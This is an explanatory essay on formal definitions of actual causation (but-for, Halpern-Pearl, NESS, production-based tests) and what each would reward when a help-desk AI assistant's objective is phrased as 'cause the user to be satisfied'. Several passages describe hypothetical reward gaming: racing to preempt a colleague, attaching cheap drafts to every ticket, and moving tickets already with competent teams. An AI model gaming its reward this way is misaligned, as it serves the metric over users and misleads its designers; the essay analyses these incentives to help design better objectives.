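# Objectives phrased as "cause X to happen": preemption, overdetermination, double prevention and omission

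## What the word "cause" adds to an objective

A causal objective, such as "cause the user to be satisfied", is a goal that an agent meets only by bringing an outcome about. An outcome objective, such as "the user is satisfied", is met whenever the outcome holds, regardless of who or what produced it. To apply a causal objective, someone has to decide on each occasion whether the agent caused the outcome. This requires a definition of actual causation, the relation between a particular event and another that it brought about. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any of them is the right one, and hopes only to show that his own is useful. The definitions tend to differ on causes that have a backup, causes that duplicate each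 other, agents that help only by removing an obstacle, and agents that help by doing nothing.

Imagine two software assistants on a company's help desk. One earns a point whenever the user ends up satisfied. The other earns a point only for causing the satisfaction. Write S = 1 if the user is satisfied and S = 0 if not. The outcome objective then pays S, and the causal objective pays as follows:

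reward = 1 if S = 1 and the assistant's conduct caused S = 1; otherwise 0.

When nobody else can help the user, the two assistants have the same incentive, because neither earns its point unless it helps. If a colleague is about to solve the user's problem, the assistant with the outcome objective will earn its point as long as it doesn't get in the way, so it can turn to another user. The assistant with the causal objective earns nothing if the colleague solves the problem, given how its designer understands the word "cause". It therefore has an incentive to solve the problem first, even if the user doesn't benefit from a faster solution.

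Designers accept that side effect because an outcome objective also rewards luck and other people's work. Some problems go away without help, and a colleague or the user solves others. Buyers of commercial software have the same worry. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has charged $0.99 each time its AI agent Fin resolves a question, and has told buyers that "you only pay when Fin does what you care about most". Its definition of a resolution is looser than that. A resolution counts if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help, which Intercom calls an assumed resolution. Intercom adds in a note that Fin must have given an actual answer. But a customer who finds the answer useless and solves the problem alone may also leave without asking for more help, and that counts as a resolution too. In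 *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on the company's forum, an Intercom customer called bosbeest asked why he would ever write to a customer in the same chat except to solve the issue. A reply, apparently from Intercom's staff, withdrew an earlier statement that a human teammate's follow-up would cancel the charge, so the company can charge for a conversation that a human finished.

### Single cases and general claims

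"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal claim, while "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer" is about a single case. Philosophers call the single-case relation actual or token causation, and a causal objective that scores each user separately depends on it. The general claim that the assistant's fixes satisfy users is easier to establish, but it doesn't determine which users count for a point. Suppose a trial finds that 80 in every 100 users are satisfied when they have the assistant and 60 in every 100 when they don't. The assistant plainly does some good, but we can't tell from the trial which of the 80 are satisfied because of it.

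*Type and Token Causality*, a blog post on causation in machine learning, distinguishes general causal knowledge, which is used to predict what will happen, from single-case judgements, which explain what has already happened or assign responsibility for it. The post also warns that simple counterfactual reasoning with a model built for general claims can misjudge single cases, especially when one cause preempts another or when several causes are each sufficient.

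### Structural equations and interventions

A structural causal model gives such judgements a precise basis. It consists of variables and equations that fix the values of some variables from the values of others. The exogenous variables take their values from factors outside the model, and a complete setting of them is called a context. Each remaining variable is endogenous and has its own equation. If the influences never run in a circle, a context determines every value, and solving the equations in order gives those values.

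On the help desk, let A = 1 mean that the assistant sends a fix and B = 1 that a backup, another agent on the same desk, sends one. AF = 1 means that the assistant's fix solves the problem, and BF = 1 that the backup's fix does. If the assistant's fix always arrives first, the equations are:

- AF = A
- BF = B ∧ ¬AF
- S = AF ∨ BF

The symbol ∧ stands for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". The context covers whatever leads the assistant and the backup to act, such as the state of the ticket queue. In a context where both send a fix, A = B = 1. Then AF = 1, and BF = 1 ∧ ¬1 = 0 because nothing is left to repair when the backup's fix arrives. Therefore S = 1 ∨ 0 = 1.

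The equals sign works in one direction only. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) compares it to an assignment in a programming language. A determines AF, but changing AF does not change A. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and leave every other equation alone. Suppose an engineer stops the assistant's fix from taking effect, so that AF = 0 replaces AF = A. The assistant has still sent the fix, so A stays at 1. The backup's equation now gives BF = 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1, and S is still 1. Someone who observed AF = 0 in the original model could infer that the assistant had sent nothing, but that inference is invalid when an intervention has set AF to 0.

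Halpern argues that defining causation with a model that already contains causal information is not circular, because the equations express the effects of interventions rather than the causes of a particular event. An engineer could establish all three help-desk equations by withholding one fix and then the other, and still not have determined whether the assistant caused the user's satisfaction on Tuesday. The equations are also deterministic, whereas some real users stay annoyed after a working fix. Halpern handles this by moving the unknown factors into the exogenous variables. The user's temper is then part of the context, and the equations above describe a context in which she is content once the problem is gone.

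### The but-for test

The oldest test of actual causation, and the standard one in law, is whether the outcome would have failed to occur but for the event. Its modern philosophical source is Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, who took up a remark of Hume's that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In the language of models, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ, in model M and context u, if two conditions hold:

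- (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ
- (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ, for some value x′ other than x

The symbol ⊨ means that what follows it is true in the given model and context, and [X ← x′] marks an intervention that sets X to x′. The event and the outcome must both have happened, and some intervention on the event must prevent the outcome. A variable with two values has only one alternative value to try.

Lewis did not use structural equations. He judged what would have happened without an event by asking what is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the event doesn't occur, and he deliberately left similarity somewhat vague. An intervention makes the comparison by a fixed rule, changing one equation and keeping the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis later relaxed the requirement for chancy outcomes, so that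 it is enough if the chance of the outcome would have been much lower without the event.

Lewis used the but-for test to define causal dependence, which he held to be sufficient but not necessary for causation. On his account, an event can cause another through a chain of events in which each depends on the one before, even if the last does not depend on the first.

### Four cases on one help desk

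Two of the four cases below use the variables A and B, and the other two need a few more. In the double prevention case, F = 1 means that a working fix is in place, T = 1 means that the system has scheduled a rollback (an automatic return to the old, faulty settings), K = 1 means that the assistant cancels the rollback, and R = 1 means that the rollback runs. In the omission case, U = 1 means that the user solves the problem alone, and I = 1 means that the assistant interrupts her, which spoils the attempt.

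| Case | Equations | Actual values | Intervention on the assistant's conduct | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | AF = A; BF = B ∧ ¬AF; S = AF ∨ BF | A = B = 1 | A ← 0 leaves S = 1 | No |
| Overdetermination | S = A ∨ B | A = B = 1 | A ← 0 leaves S = 1 | No |
| Double prevention | R = T ∧ ¬K; S = F ∧ ¬R | T = F = K = 1 | K ← 0 makes S = 0 | Yes |
| Omission | S = U ∧ ¬I | U = 1, I = 0 | I ← 1 makes S = 0 | Yes |

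**Preemption.** If the assistant had sent nothing, the backup's fix would have worked and the user would have been just as satisfied. By the but-for test, the assistant therefore did not cause the satisfaction, even though its fix solved the problem. The equations have the same form as a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) calls the judgement that the preempting event, here Suzy's throw, is a cause nearly universal, and names Beckers and Vennekens as dissenters.

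Someone who wrote "cause the user to be satisfied" would presumably agree with the majority and object to the test for two reasons. First, the test doesn't distinguish the assistant, whose fix worked, from the backup, whose fix came too late, because setting B ← 0 also leaves S = 1. Second, the assistant's reward depends on something outside its own work. Without the backup, the same fix for the same user earns a full point, so a company that adds a backup for reliability stops rewarding the assistant for work that hasn't changed.

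Lewis's chains do not help here, because a chain from A to S would have to pass through AF, and S does not depend on AF either. If AF is set to 0, the backup's fix works instead. Chains do help if the backup stands down early, for example when it sees the assistant start work, because the outcome then depends on the assistant's fix. Here the backup never stands down, and its fix fails only because the problem is already gone. Later definitions give the majority verdict in other ways, such as holding BF at its actual value of 0 while varying A.

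**Overdetermination.** Both fixes take effect at the same moment, and either would have been enough. In Halpern's counterpart, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and the forest is dry enough for either to burn it down. The user is dissatisfied only if both A and B are set to 0, so under the but-for test, neither agent caused the user to be satisfied.

The but-for test cannot separate this case from preemption. Substituting the equations for AF and BF into the preemption model gives S = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A), which is equivalent to S = A ∨ B. Satisfaction therefore depends on the two agents' actions in the same way in both models, and the but-for test, applied to A or B, checks only that dependence.

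In the preemption case the designer knows which answer she wanted, but here she may not. Lewis himself lacked firm opinions about symmetrical overdetermination, so he set it aside as useless for testing theories. If she gives each agent a point, she gives two points for one satisfied user. If she follows the test, neither agent gets a point, even though each did enough to solve the problem.

**Double prevention.** The assistant prevents the rollback, which would have prevented the satisfaction. If K is set to 0, then R = 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1 and S = 1 ∧ ¬1 = 0, so the cancellation passes the but-for test. The fix also passes, since F ← 0 makes S = 0. The assistant that kept the fix in place therefore counts as a cause just as much as whoever wrote it, and receives the same full point it would have received for solving the problem. A designer who chose the causal wording to avoid rewarding the assistant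 for other people's work may feel that she is still partly doing so.

Several philosophers would reject the verdict. Some theories require a physical process, such as a transfer of energy, to connect a cause to its effect, and no such process connects a cancelled rollback to a contented user. Aronson argued in 1971 that releasing the catch on a stretched spring merely enables the attached weight to accelerate and does not cause it to. But Schaffer points out that many ordinary causes work by double prevention, including the release of a catapult that sends a rock through a window, and few people would deny that the person who released it broke the window. A rule that never rewards the removal of obstacles would likewise give an assistant no reward for a good deal of useful work.

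**Omission.** The user solves her own problem and the assistant leaves her alone. If it had interrupted, she would have failed (I ← 1 gives S = 1 ∧ ¬1 = 0). Its silence is therefore a but-for cause of her satisfaction, and it receives the full point. The causal wording was meant to stop the assistant from being rewarded for other people's work, but here it rewards an assistant that did nothing, while the assistant whose fix solved the problem in the preemption case receives no reward.

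One solution is to deny that absences can be causes, as Armstrong did. Lewis's 1973 analysis covered only events, though he later extended it to their absences. The designer might hesitate to follow Armstrong, because she sometimes wants the assistant to leave the user alone. But if absences count as causes, then adding a variable for each colleague who could have telephoned the user at the wrong moment makes every one of them a but-for cause of the user's satisfaction. In a standard example from the literature, a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and the flowers die. The Queen didn't water them either, so she passes the but-for test as easily as the gardener does. Most people blame the gardener because watering the flowers was the gardener's job, but the equation S = U ∧ ¬I doesn't include whose job it was to do what.

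## Choosing a test: the three Halpern–Pearl definitions

In the preemption case, the but-for test doesn't identify the assistant's fix as a cause, because the backup's fix would have worked instead. One repair is to apply the test to a slightly altered situation, but this requires a rule about which alterations are legitimate. If the backup had sent nothing, the user's satisfaction would have depended on the assistant's fix, which suggests that the fix was a cause. Without a rule, the same reasoning also suggests that the backup's fix was a cause, since the user's satisfaction would have depended on it if the assistant had sent nothing. In fact, the backup's fix arrived too late to do anything.

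The best-known rules come from Halpern and his fellow computer scientist Judea Pearl. They published the original definition in *Causes and Explanations* (2001, online copy 2013) and an updated one in the paper's journal version (2005, online copy 2008). Halpern proposed the modified definition in 2015. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) calls the resulting account a widely accepted baseline on which many other definitions build. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls it the most influential account of actual causation but argues that neither it nor a later rival should be the final definition.

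### The conditions

All three definitions have the same form. In a model M and a context u, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ
- AC2: φ depends on X = x in a sense that differs between the versions
- AC3: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2

X can stand for several variables, so a cause may be a conjunction such as A = 1 ∧ B = 1. AC1 requires that the candidate cause and the outcome both happened. AC3 rules out conjunctions with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

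AC2 does most of the work. Under the original definition, the evaluator (whoever applies the definition to a case) divides the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and the variables through which X affects the outcome, which Halpern and Pearl think of as the active causal process. W contains the rest. The evaluator then looks for alternative values x′ for X, and values w for W, that satisfy both of these:

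- AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
- AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

AC2(a) is the but-for test in an altered situation. The values w don't have to be the actual ones, so the evaluator may imagine that the backup sent nothing even though it sent a fix. On its own, this test would be far too permissive, because an alteration can disturb the process that led to the outcome instead of merely revealing it. AC2(b) guards against this by requiring that the outcome still hold when X has its actual value and W is altered, and that it continue to hold if the evaluator resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values, z*.

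The updated definition keeps AC2(a) and strengthens the safeguard:

- AC2(bᵘ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The evaluator may still imagine non-actual values for the variables in W, but the outcome must now occur even when she changes only some of them and lets the equations determine the rest.

The modified definition replaces all of this with one line. For some set W of endogenous variables, whose actual values are w*, and some alternative values x′ for X:

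- AC2(aᵐ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

The evaluator can now change only X and freeze other variables at their actual values, which stops them from responding when X changes. No safeguard is necessary, because if X also keeps its actual value, freezing the other variables at theirs makes no difference and φ holds by AC1. Halpern calls the frozen variables, their values and x′ together a witness. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) builds on this version because it is the simplest to state and the easiest to work with.

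### Preemption: which fix worked

In the preemption model (AF = A; BF = B ∧ ¬AF; S = AF ∨ BF), every variable has the actual value 1 except BF, which is 0.

To show that A = 1 is a cause under the modified definition, the evaluator freezes BF at 0 and sets A to 0:

- AF = A = 0
- BF = 0, because the evaluator has frozen it (its equation would have given 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1)
- S = 0 ∨ 0 = 0

The user is dissatisfied, so AC2(aᵐ) holds. AC1 holds because both A = 1 and S = 1 actually happened, and AC3 holds because a single event has no smaller part that could violate it. The assistant's fix is therefore a cause of the user's satisfaction.

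In the scenario the evaluator has just imagined, the backup sends a good fix and nobody else has solved the problem, yet the fix doesn't work. This is slightly strange, but Halpern allows it because it matches how people argue about such cases. In the rock-throwing version, AF stands for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BF for Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact. Asked why Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, people point out that her rock hit it and his did not. Freezing BF at 0 holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle while the evaluator asks what Suzy's throw contributed.

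No such argument works for the backup. If the evaluator sets B to 0, AF is still 1 and S = 1 ∨ BF = 1. Freezing A, AF or BF doesn't change the result, because all three keep their actual values when B is 0. B = 1 isn't part of a larger cause either. Any larger set of changes that makes the user dissatisfied must include A or AF, and each of those is a cause by itself, so AC3 rules out the larger set.

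The original and updated definitions give the same verdicts but take more steps. For the assistant, the evaluator puts B in W and sets it to 0. The user is then satisfied if A = 1 and dissatisfied if A = 0, and stays satisfied if the evaluator resets AF to 1 or BF to 0 while A = 1. For the backup, the evaluator can put A in W and set it to 0, so that S = 1 if B = 1 and S = 0 if B = 0. But AC2(b) also requires the user to be satisfied when the evaluator resets BF to its actual value of 0, and this setting fails because S = 0 ∨ 0 = 0.

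Other choices of W fail for the same reason. B can affect S only through BF, so BF must be in Z. S depends on B only when AF is 0, and resetting BF to 0 then makes the user dissatisfied. The result under every version therefore depends on the fact that the backup's fix did nothing. Under the modified definition, this fact shows that the assistant is a cause, and under the other two it shows that the backup isn't.

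This answers both objections to the but-for test in the preemption case. The definitions distinguish the agent whose fix worked from the one whose fix came too late, and the assistant keeps its point whether or not the company has installed a backup. This works only because the model includes AF and BF. In a model whose only equation is S = A ∨ B, the two agents are interchangeable, so no version of the definition can distinguish them.

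### Overdetermination: the forest fire

In Halpern's dry forest example, L stands for the lightning, MD for the arsonist's match and FF for the fire. The equation is FF = L ∨ MD, which has the same form as the help desk's S = A ∨ B, and both L and MD are 1.

Under the original and updated definitions, the evaluator can suppose that the arsonist dropped no match (MD = 0). There is then a fire if and only if lightning strikes, so L = 1 is a cause. By the same argument, MD = 1 is also a cause. On the help desk, each of the two agents likewise caused the user to be satisfied.

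When the evaluator tests lightning under the modified definition, she can freeze MD only at 1, because the arsonist did drop the match. If she sets L to 0, the forest burns whether or not she freezes MD. Lightning alone is therefore not a cause, and neither is the match. Setting both L and MD to 0 prevents the fire, and since changing only one of them would not, the pair also satisfies AC3. The cause of the fire is the conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1, and each event is part of a cause.

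In 2001, Halpern and Pearl considered letting the evaluator hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. They rejected this restriction because they thought some genuine causes show up only when other variables are set to values they didn't have. Their first example was two arsonists who each drop a match that would have been sufficient by itself. Halpern adopted the restriction in 2015, in the modified definition. The restriction is acceptable because the definition also identifies parts of causes, and Halpern observes that these often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes.

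Whether this is an improvement is debatable, and Halpern himself sees merit on both sides. Many people would say without hesitation that the lightning caused the fire, and under the earlier definitions it did. But under those definitions, the lightning and the match are also each causes in a wetter forest that burns only if there is both lightning and a match (FF = L ∧ MD). Under the modified definition, each event is a but-for cause in the wet forest, and so a cause in its own right, but only part of a cause in the dry one.

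Because of this distinction, someone writing a causal objective may make a choice without noticing it. "Reward the assistant if its fix was a cause" and "reward the assistant if its fix was a cause or part of one" give the same result in cases of preemption. But when two agents' fixes take effect at the same moment, neither agent earns the reward under the first wording, and both do under the second.

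### The gun loader

The original definition lasted only a few years, because Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which it was too generous. A prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second person shoots it, or if a third loads and shoots a gun of his own. With the letters now standing for these three people's actions, and D for the death:

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

In fact A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The first person loaded the gun, the second never fired it, and the third killed the prisoner. Intuitively, loading the unfired gun didn't cause the death, but it counts as a cause under the original definition. The evaluator puts B and C in W and sets B to 1 and C to 0. Then the second person fires and the third does nothing, so the prisoner dies if A = 1 and survives if A = 0. AC2(b) doesn't rule this out, because it checks the outcome only with both changes in place.

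AC2(bᵘ) fixes this by also requiring the prisoner to die if the evaluator makes only one of the alterations. If she sets C to 0 but leaves B at its actual value of 0, then D = (1 ∧ 0) ∨ 0 = 0 and the prisoner survives, so the loading is not a cause. The modified definition gives the same answer with less work. C stays 1 whatever the evaluator freezes, so the prisoner dies whether or not anyone loaded the other gun.

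The same equation appears in ordinary engineering. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies the definitions to the fish doorbell in Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera feed and ring a virtual bell so that an operator will open a lock for migrating fish. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator miss the fish. Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator is alert. The public's failure is then a cause of the lock staying shut under the original definition, but not under the updated one.

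Caltais and colleagues also show that the original definition does not count the public as a cause if the model includes another variable for whether the alert as a whole failed. That variable is 0 because the operator was alert, and resetting it to 0 makes the test fail, just as resetting BF did for the backup. An engineer could therefore keep the original definition and repair the model, but only if she notices that the variable is missing.

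A help-desk assistant might draft a fix that takes effect only if a colleague approves it. The colleague never looks at the draft, and somebody else solves the problem another way. Let A be the draft, B the approval, C the other solution and S the problem being solved. In a model with the single equation S = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, an objective that uses the original definition rewards the assistant for the unused draft. An assistant that can produce drafts with little effort would have a reason to attach one to every ticket.

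### Voters who lost

The updated definition still lets the evaluator imagine values that the other variables didn't have, and this produces odd results of its own. In an example Halpern takes from Livengood, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated definitions, each of the 17 votes for A is a cause of A's victory, but the 2 votes for B are not, because a B voter's only alternative is to vote for A, which could not stop A from winning.

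Now add a candidate C, for whom nobody votes, so that the result is 17–2–0. The evaluator may imagine that 8 of A's voters chose C instead:

| | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 17 | 2 | 0 | A wins |
| 8 of A's voters move to C | 9 | 2 | 8 | A wins |
| One of B's voters also moves to C | 9 | 1 | 9 | Tie |

In the imagined election, A wins if this B voter stays with B and only ties if she moves to C, so AC2(a) holds. AC2(bᵘ) also holds, because returning any of the 8 to A only increases A's lead. The vote against A is therefore a cause of A's victory, but only because C was on the ballot. If a company rewarded its agents for causing a proposal to be adopted, agents that voted against it could collect the reward.

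The modified definition avoids this. The evaluator can only freeze votes as people cast them, so she has to find a group of voters who could have denied A the win by voting differently. If 8 of A's voters had chosen B, B would have won 10–9. If only 7 had switched, A would still have won with 10 of the 19 votes. Any 8 of A's 17 voters therefore form a cause, and each of the 17 is part of one. The B voters belong to none, because any group that could have stopped A must contain at least 8 A voters, who could have done so on their own.

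The same trouble arises outside elections. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, a second company dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 are enough, the deaths are overdetermined. If it takes 80, the first company killed the fish by itself, and under the modified definition it is the only cause. Under the other two definitions, whether the second company is also a cause depends on what the first could have dumped. The second company is not a cause if the first could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, but it is a cause if the first could have dumped 50, because the second company's 60 would then have made the difference.

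A designer who adopts the original or updated definition therefore has to specify every value each variable could have taken, including options no agent ever uses, and any of them may change who receives a point. Under the modified definition, she has to specify alternatives only for the candidate causes.

### How the versions fit together

Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions. This is because when W is empty, AC2(a) and AC2(aᵐ) reduce to the but-for test, and the safeguards hold automatically because the evaluator has altered nothing.

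The second is that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two. The help desk's overdetermination case shows how the proof works. The modified cause is A = 1 ∧ B = 1. To show that A = 1 is a cause under the original definition, the evaluator puts B in W and sets it to 0. Setting A to 0 as well makes the user dissatisfied, so AC2(a) holds. She then returns A to 1 and leaves B at 0. The user must now be satisfied, as AC2(b) requires, because otherwise changing B alone would have prevented the outcome, so B = 1 would have been a cause by itself and the pair would have violated AC3. The full proof handles the various resets in the same way.

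Caltais and colleagues add, from the earlier literature, that every part of a cause under the updated definition is a cause under the original. The three definitions are therefore nested, with the original the most permissive. The reverse implications do not hold. Loading the unfired gun counts as a cause only under the original definition, and the vote for B in the three-way election counts under the original and updated definitions but not under the modified one.

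The versions also differ in how hard they are to apply. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every model, but anyone given a witness can check it quickly. The problem is in general harder under the original definition, because even a correct witness has to pass AC2(b) for every subset of Z. If every variable has only two values, as in the help desk example, the problem is NP-complete under the original definition too. These difficulties don't matter for a five-variable model that somebody can check by hand, but they could matter for an objective that has to score thousands of tickets against a detailed model of the desk.

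### What each objective would pay for

The table applies the tests to the four running cases, with a separate row for the backup whose fix came too late.

| Case and conduct | But-for | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption: assistant's fix (A = 1) | No | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Preemption: backup's late fix (B = 1) | No | No | No | No |
| Overdetermination: assistant's fix (A = 1) | No | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
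| Double prevention: cancelling the rollback (K = 1) | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Omission: not interrupting (I = 0) | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

An objective that uses the but-for test rewards an agent only for help that nobody else would have given. The original definition also rewards a fix that a colleague would otherwise have made, and rewards both agents if their fixes take effect together. Its verdicts are all-or-nothing, so each agent gets a full point even if a dozen others did the same thing, unless the designer adds a rule for dividing credit. It can also reward preparations that had no effect, such as the unused draft. The updated definition doesn't reward those preparations, but it can still reward an agent that worked against the outcome, as the losing voters did.

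Under the modified definition, the result depends on the objective's wording. An objective that rewards only causes gives the assistant its point for preemption but not for overdetermination. If it also rewards parts of causes, the results match those under the original and updated definitions in all four running cases, and there is still no reward for the losing voters or the unused draft.

However, an objective that rewards parts of causes can reward useless actions. In an example Halpern takes from Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, although the assassin has already decided not to poison it. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause of the employer's survival, together with the assassin's restraint. The help desk's equivalent is an assistant that cancels a rollback when none is scheduled (T = 0 and K = 1). Changing K alone leaves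 the user satisfied, while changing both K and T lets the rollback run. Under the modified definition, the useless cancellation therefore earns a point if the objective rewards parts of causes. It also earns one under the original and updated definitions. Halpern would discount it by asking how normal the imagined situation is, which none of the three definitions does by itself.

The choice between the definitions makes no difference for double prevention and omission. Cancelling a scheduled rollback and leaving the user alone are both but-for causes, and every but-for cause counts under all three definitions. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event that enables another is one of its causes. A designer who doesn't want to reward either kind of conduct will need a different test, such as whether the agent produced the outcome.

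## Tests that ask whether the agent produced the outcome

Sending a fix and cancelling a rollback can both count as causes of the user's satisfaction, but in different ways. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) argues that there are two kinds of causal relation. One is dependence, which the but-for test checks. The other is production, in which an event brings about the outcome through a chain of intermediate steps. In the preemption case, the assistant's fix produces the user's satisfaction, although the satisfaction doesn't depend on it. In the double prevention case, the satisfaction depends on cancelling the rollback, but no chain of events connects the two, because the rollback never ran.

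Dependence and production obey different principles. Dependence allows omissions to be causes. Production is transitive, so whatever produces a producer of the outcome also produces the outcome. Production runs through a connected series of events, and only that series and the laws of nature determine whether it holds, so an unused backup makes no difference. Hall considered dependence easy to define. He offered only a speculative definition of production, limited to deterministic laws that don't allow causation backward in time or across gaps in time, and he was much more confident of the distinction than of the definition.

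Cabalar and Fandinno (2016), in *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs*, illustrate the difference between producing an outcome and enabling it with a story about James Bond. Dr. No spikes Bond's drink with a drug that paralyses anyone who hasn't had the antidote. MI6 gives Bond the antidote every day except on holidays, and today is a holiday. Bond's paralysis depends on the holiday, which Cabalar and Fandinno call an enabler, but only the drug produces it.

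An objective that rewarded only production would reward the assistant for its fix in the preemption case, but not for cancelling the rollback or leaving the user alone. To use such an objective, a designer needs a definition of production that works on structural equations.

### Routing a ticket between two good teams

Production also matters when an agent merely chooses how an outcome comes about. Suppose the assistant routes a ticket to one of two teams, either of which would satisfy the user. S = 1 now means that the assistant chooses the first team and S = 0 that it chooses the second. C1 and C2 stand for the teams handling the ticket, and Y replaces S as the letter for the user's satisfaction, here and in the preemption model. The equations are:

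- C1 = S
- C2 = ¬S
- Y = C1 ∨ C2

The assistant chooses the first team, so S = 1, C1 = 1, C2 = 0 and Y = 1. If it had chosen the second, Y would still have been 1. Philosophers call such a choice a switch, after a railway example in which the two tracks rejoin further on. Intuitively the routing didn't cause the satisfaction, and it fails the but-for test. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, however, the evaluator can freeze C2 at its actual value and set S to 0:

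- C1 = S = 0
- C2 = 0, because the evaluator has frozen it (its equation would have given 1)
- Y = 0 ∨ 0 = 0

The user is dissatisfied, so the routing is a cause under the modified definition, and therefore also under the original and updated definitions, which accept everything that the modified one does. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the same equations, in an example with a light and two circuits, to argue that these definitions test for dependence and overlook production. Freezing C2 here is the same step as freezing BF in the preemption case.

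S = 0 would also have been a cause, by the same argument with C1 frozen. An objective built on this definition therefore rewards the assistant for every ticket it routes, wherever the ticket goes. If the designer rewards actions but not omissions, the assistant has a reason to move tickets that were already with a competent team.

### NESS and its descendants

An older test from legal theory looks only at conditions that actually held. Richard Wright proposed in 1985 that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of such conditions. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, puts this into structural equations:

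- A set of values is sufficient for Y = y if the equation for Y gives y whatever values the remaining variables take.
- X = x is a direct NESS cause of Y = y if it belongs to a set of actual values that is sufficient for Y = y, and the set is not sufficient without it.
- X = x is a NESS cause of Y = y if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

In the preemption model (AF = A; BF = B ∧ ¬AF; Y = AF ∨ BF), A = 1 is sufficient for AF = 1, which is sufficient for Y = 1, so the assistant's fix is a NESS cause. The backup's fix is not a NESS cause, because AF = 1 makes BF = 0 whatever B is. But the routing is also a NESS cause, through C1.

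NESS also counts the assistant's inaction as a cause of the user's satisfaction when the assistant sends nothing and the backup solves the problem. In that case, A = 0 gives AF = 0, AF = 0 and B = 1 together give BF = 1, and BF = 1 gives Y = 1. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next. Beckers calls the equivalent verdict about Suzy unacceptable. An objective based on NESS would reward the assistant for the ticket whether it did the work or left it to the backup.

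Beckers and Joost Vennekens had already proposed a stricter definition, without realising that it was related to NESS. In its simpler form, X = x is a cause of Y = y if it is a NESS cause and some alternative value of X would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. This rules out the routing as a cause, because S = 0 would also have led to satisfaction, through C2. Unfortunately, it also rules out the assistant's fix in the preemption case, because sending nothing would have been a NESS cause too. Each agent still counts as a cause in the overdetermination case (Y = A ∨ B), because A = 0 starts no chain to Y = 1, and the same holds for B = 0.

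Asymmetry is the idea that a cause and its alternative cannot both produce the outcome. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) rejects it as a general principle. The paper argues that we find causes by imagining changes to a situation, but asymmetry doesn't let us imagine any changes when we check whether the alternative value would have played a different role.

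Beckers's replacement, the counterfactual NESS definition or CNESS, compares the routes by which the two values lead to the outcome. X = x is a cause if it is a NESS cause along some path, and some alternative value would not have been a NESS cause along that path or any part of it. This gives the following verdicts:

- The assistant's fix leads to satisfaction through AF alone. Sending nothing would have led there through AF and BF, and BF is not on the first path, so the fix is a cause.
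- If the assistant sends nothing, the path runs through AF and BF. Sending a fix would have used only AF, which is part of that path, so doing nothing is not a cause.
- The routing leads to satisfaction through C1, and the alternative would have used C2, so the routing is a cause.

CNESS thus restores the assistant's point for solving the problem, but it also restores the point for routing.

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) instead uses equations that can leave several values possible. The evaluator simplifies the model by deleting some causal links, under conditions that preserve the dependences in the actual situation. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in one of these simplified models. In the preemption case, she can delete the link from BF to Y, so that Y = 1 if AF = 1, but Y may be either 0 or 1 if AF = 0. In this simplified model,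 the user might have been dissatisfied without the assistant's fix, so the fix is a cause. Lee and Bareinboim show that deleting the link from C2 to Y has the same effect in the switch, so the routing again counts as a cause.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim combine dependence and production in one definition. X = x causes Y = y if there are an alternative value x′ and a set W of other variables, with values w′, that satisfy three conditions:

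- **Dependence.** Setting X to x′ and W to w′ changes the outcome, and no smaller part of this combined change could do so. W may include only variables that would keep their actual values if X alone changed, but w′ need not be those actual values.
- **Production.** There is a path from X to Y on which every intermediate variable changes its value in the imagined situation and is itself a cause of Y = y.
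- **Asymmetry.** If X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have satisfied the first two conditions for the same outcome.

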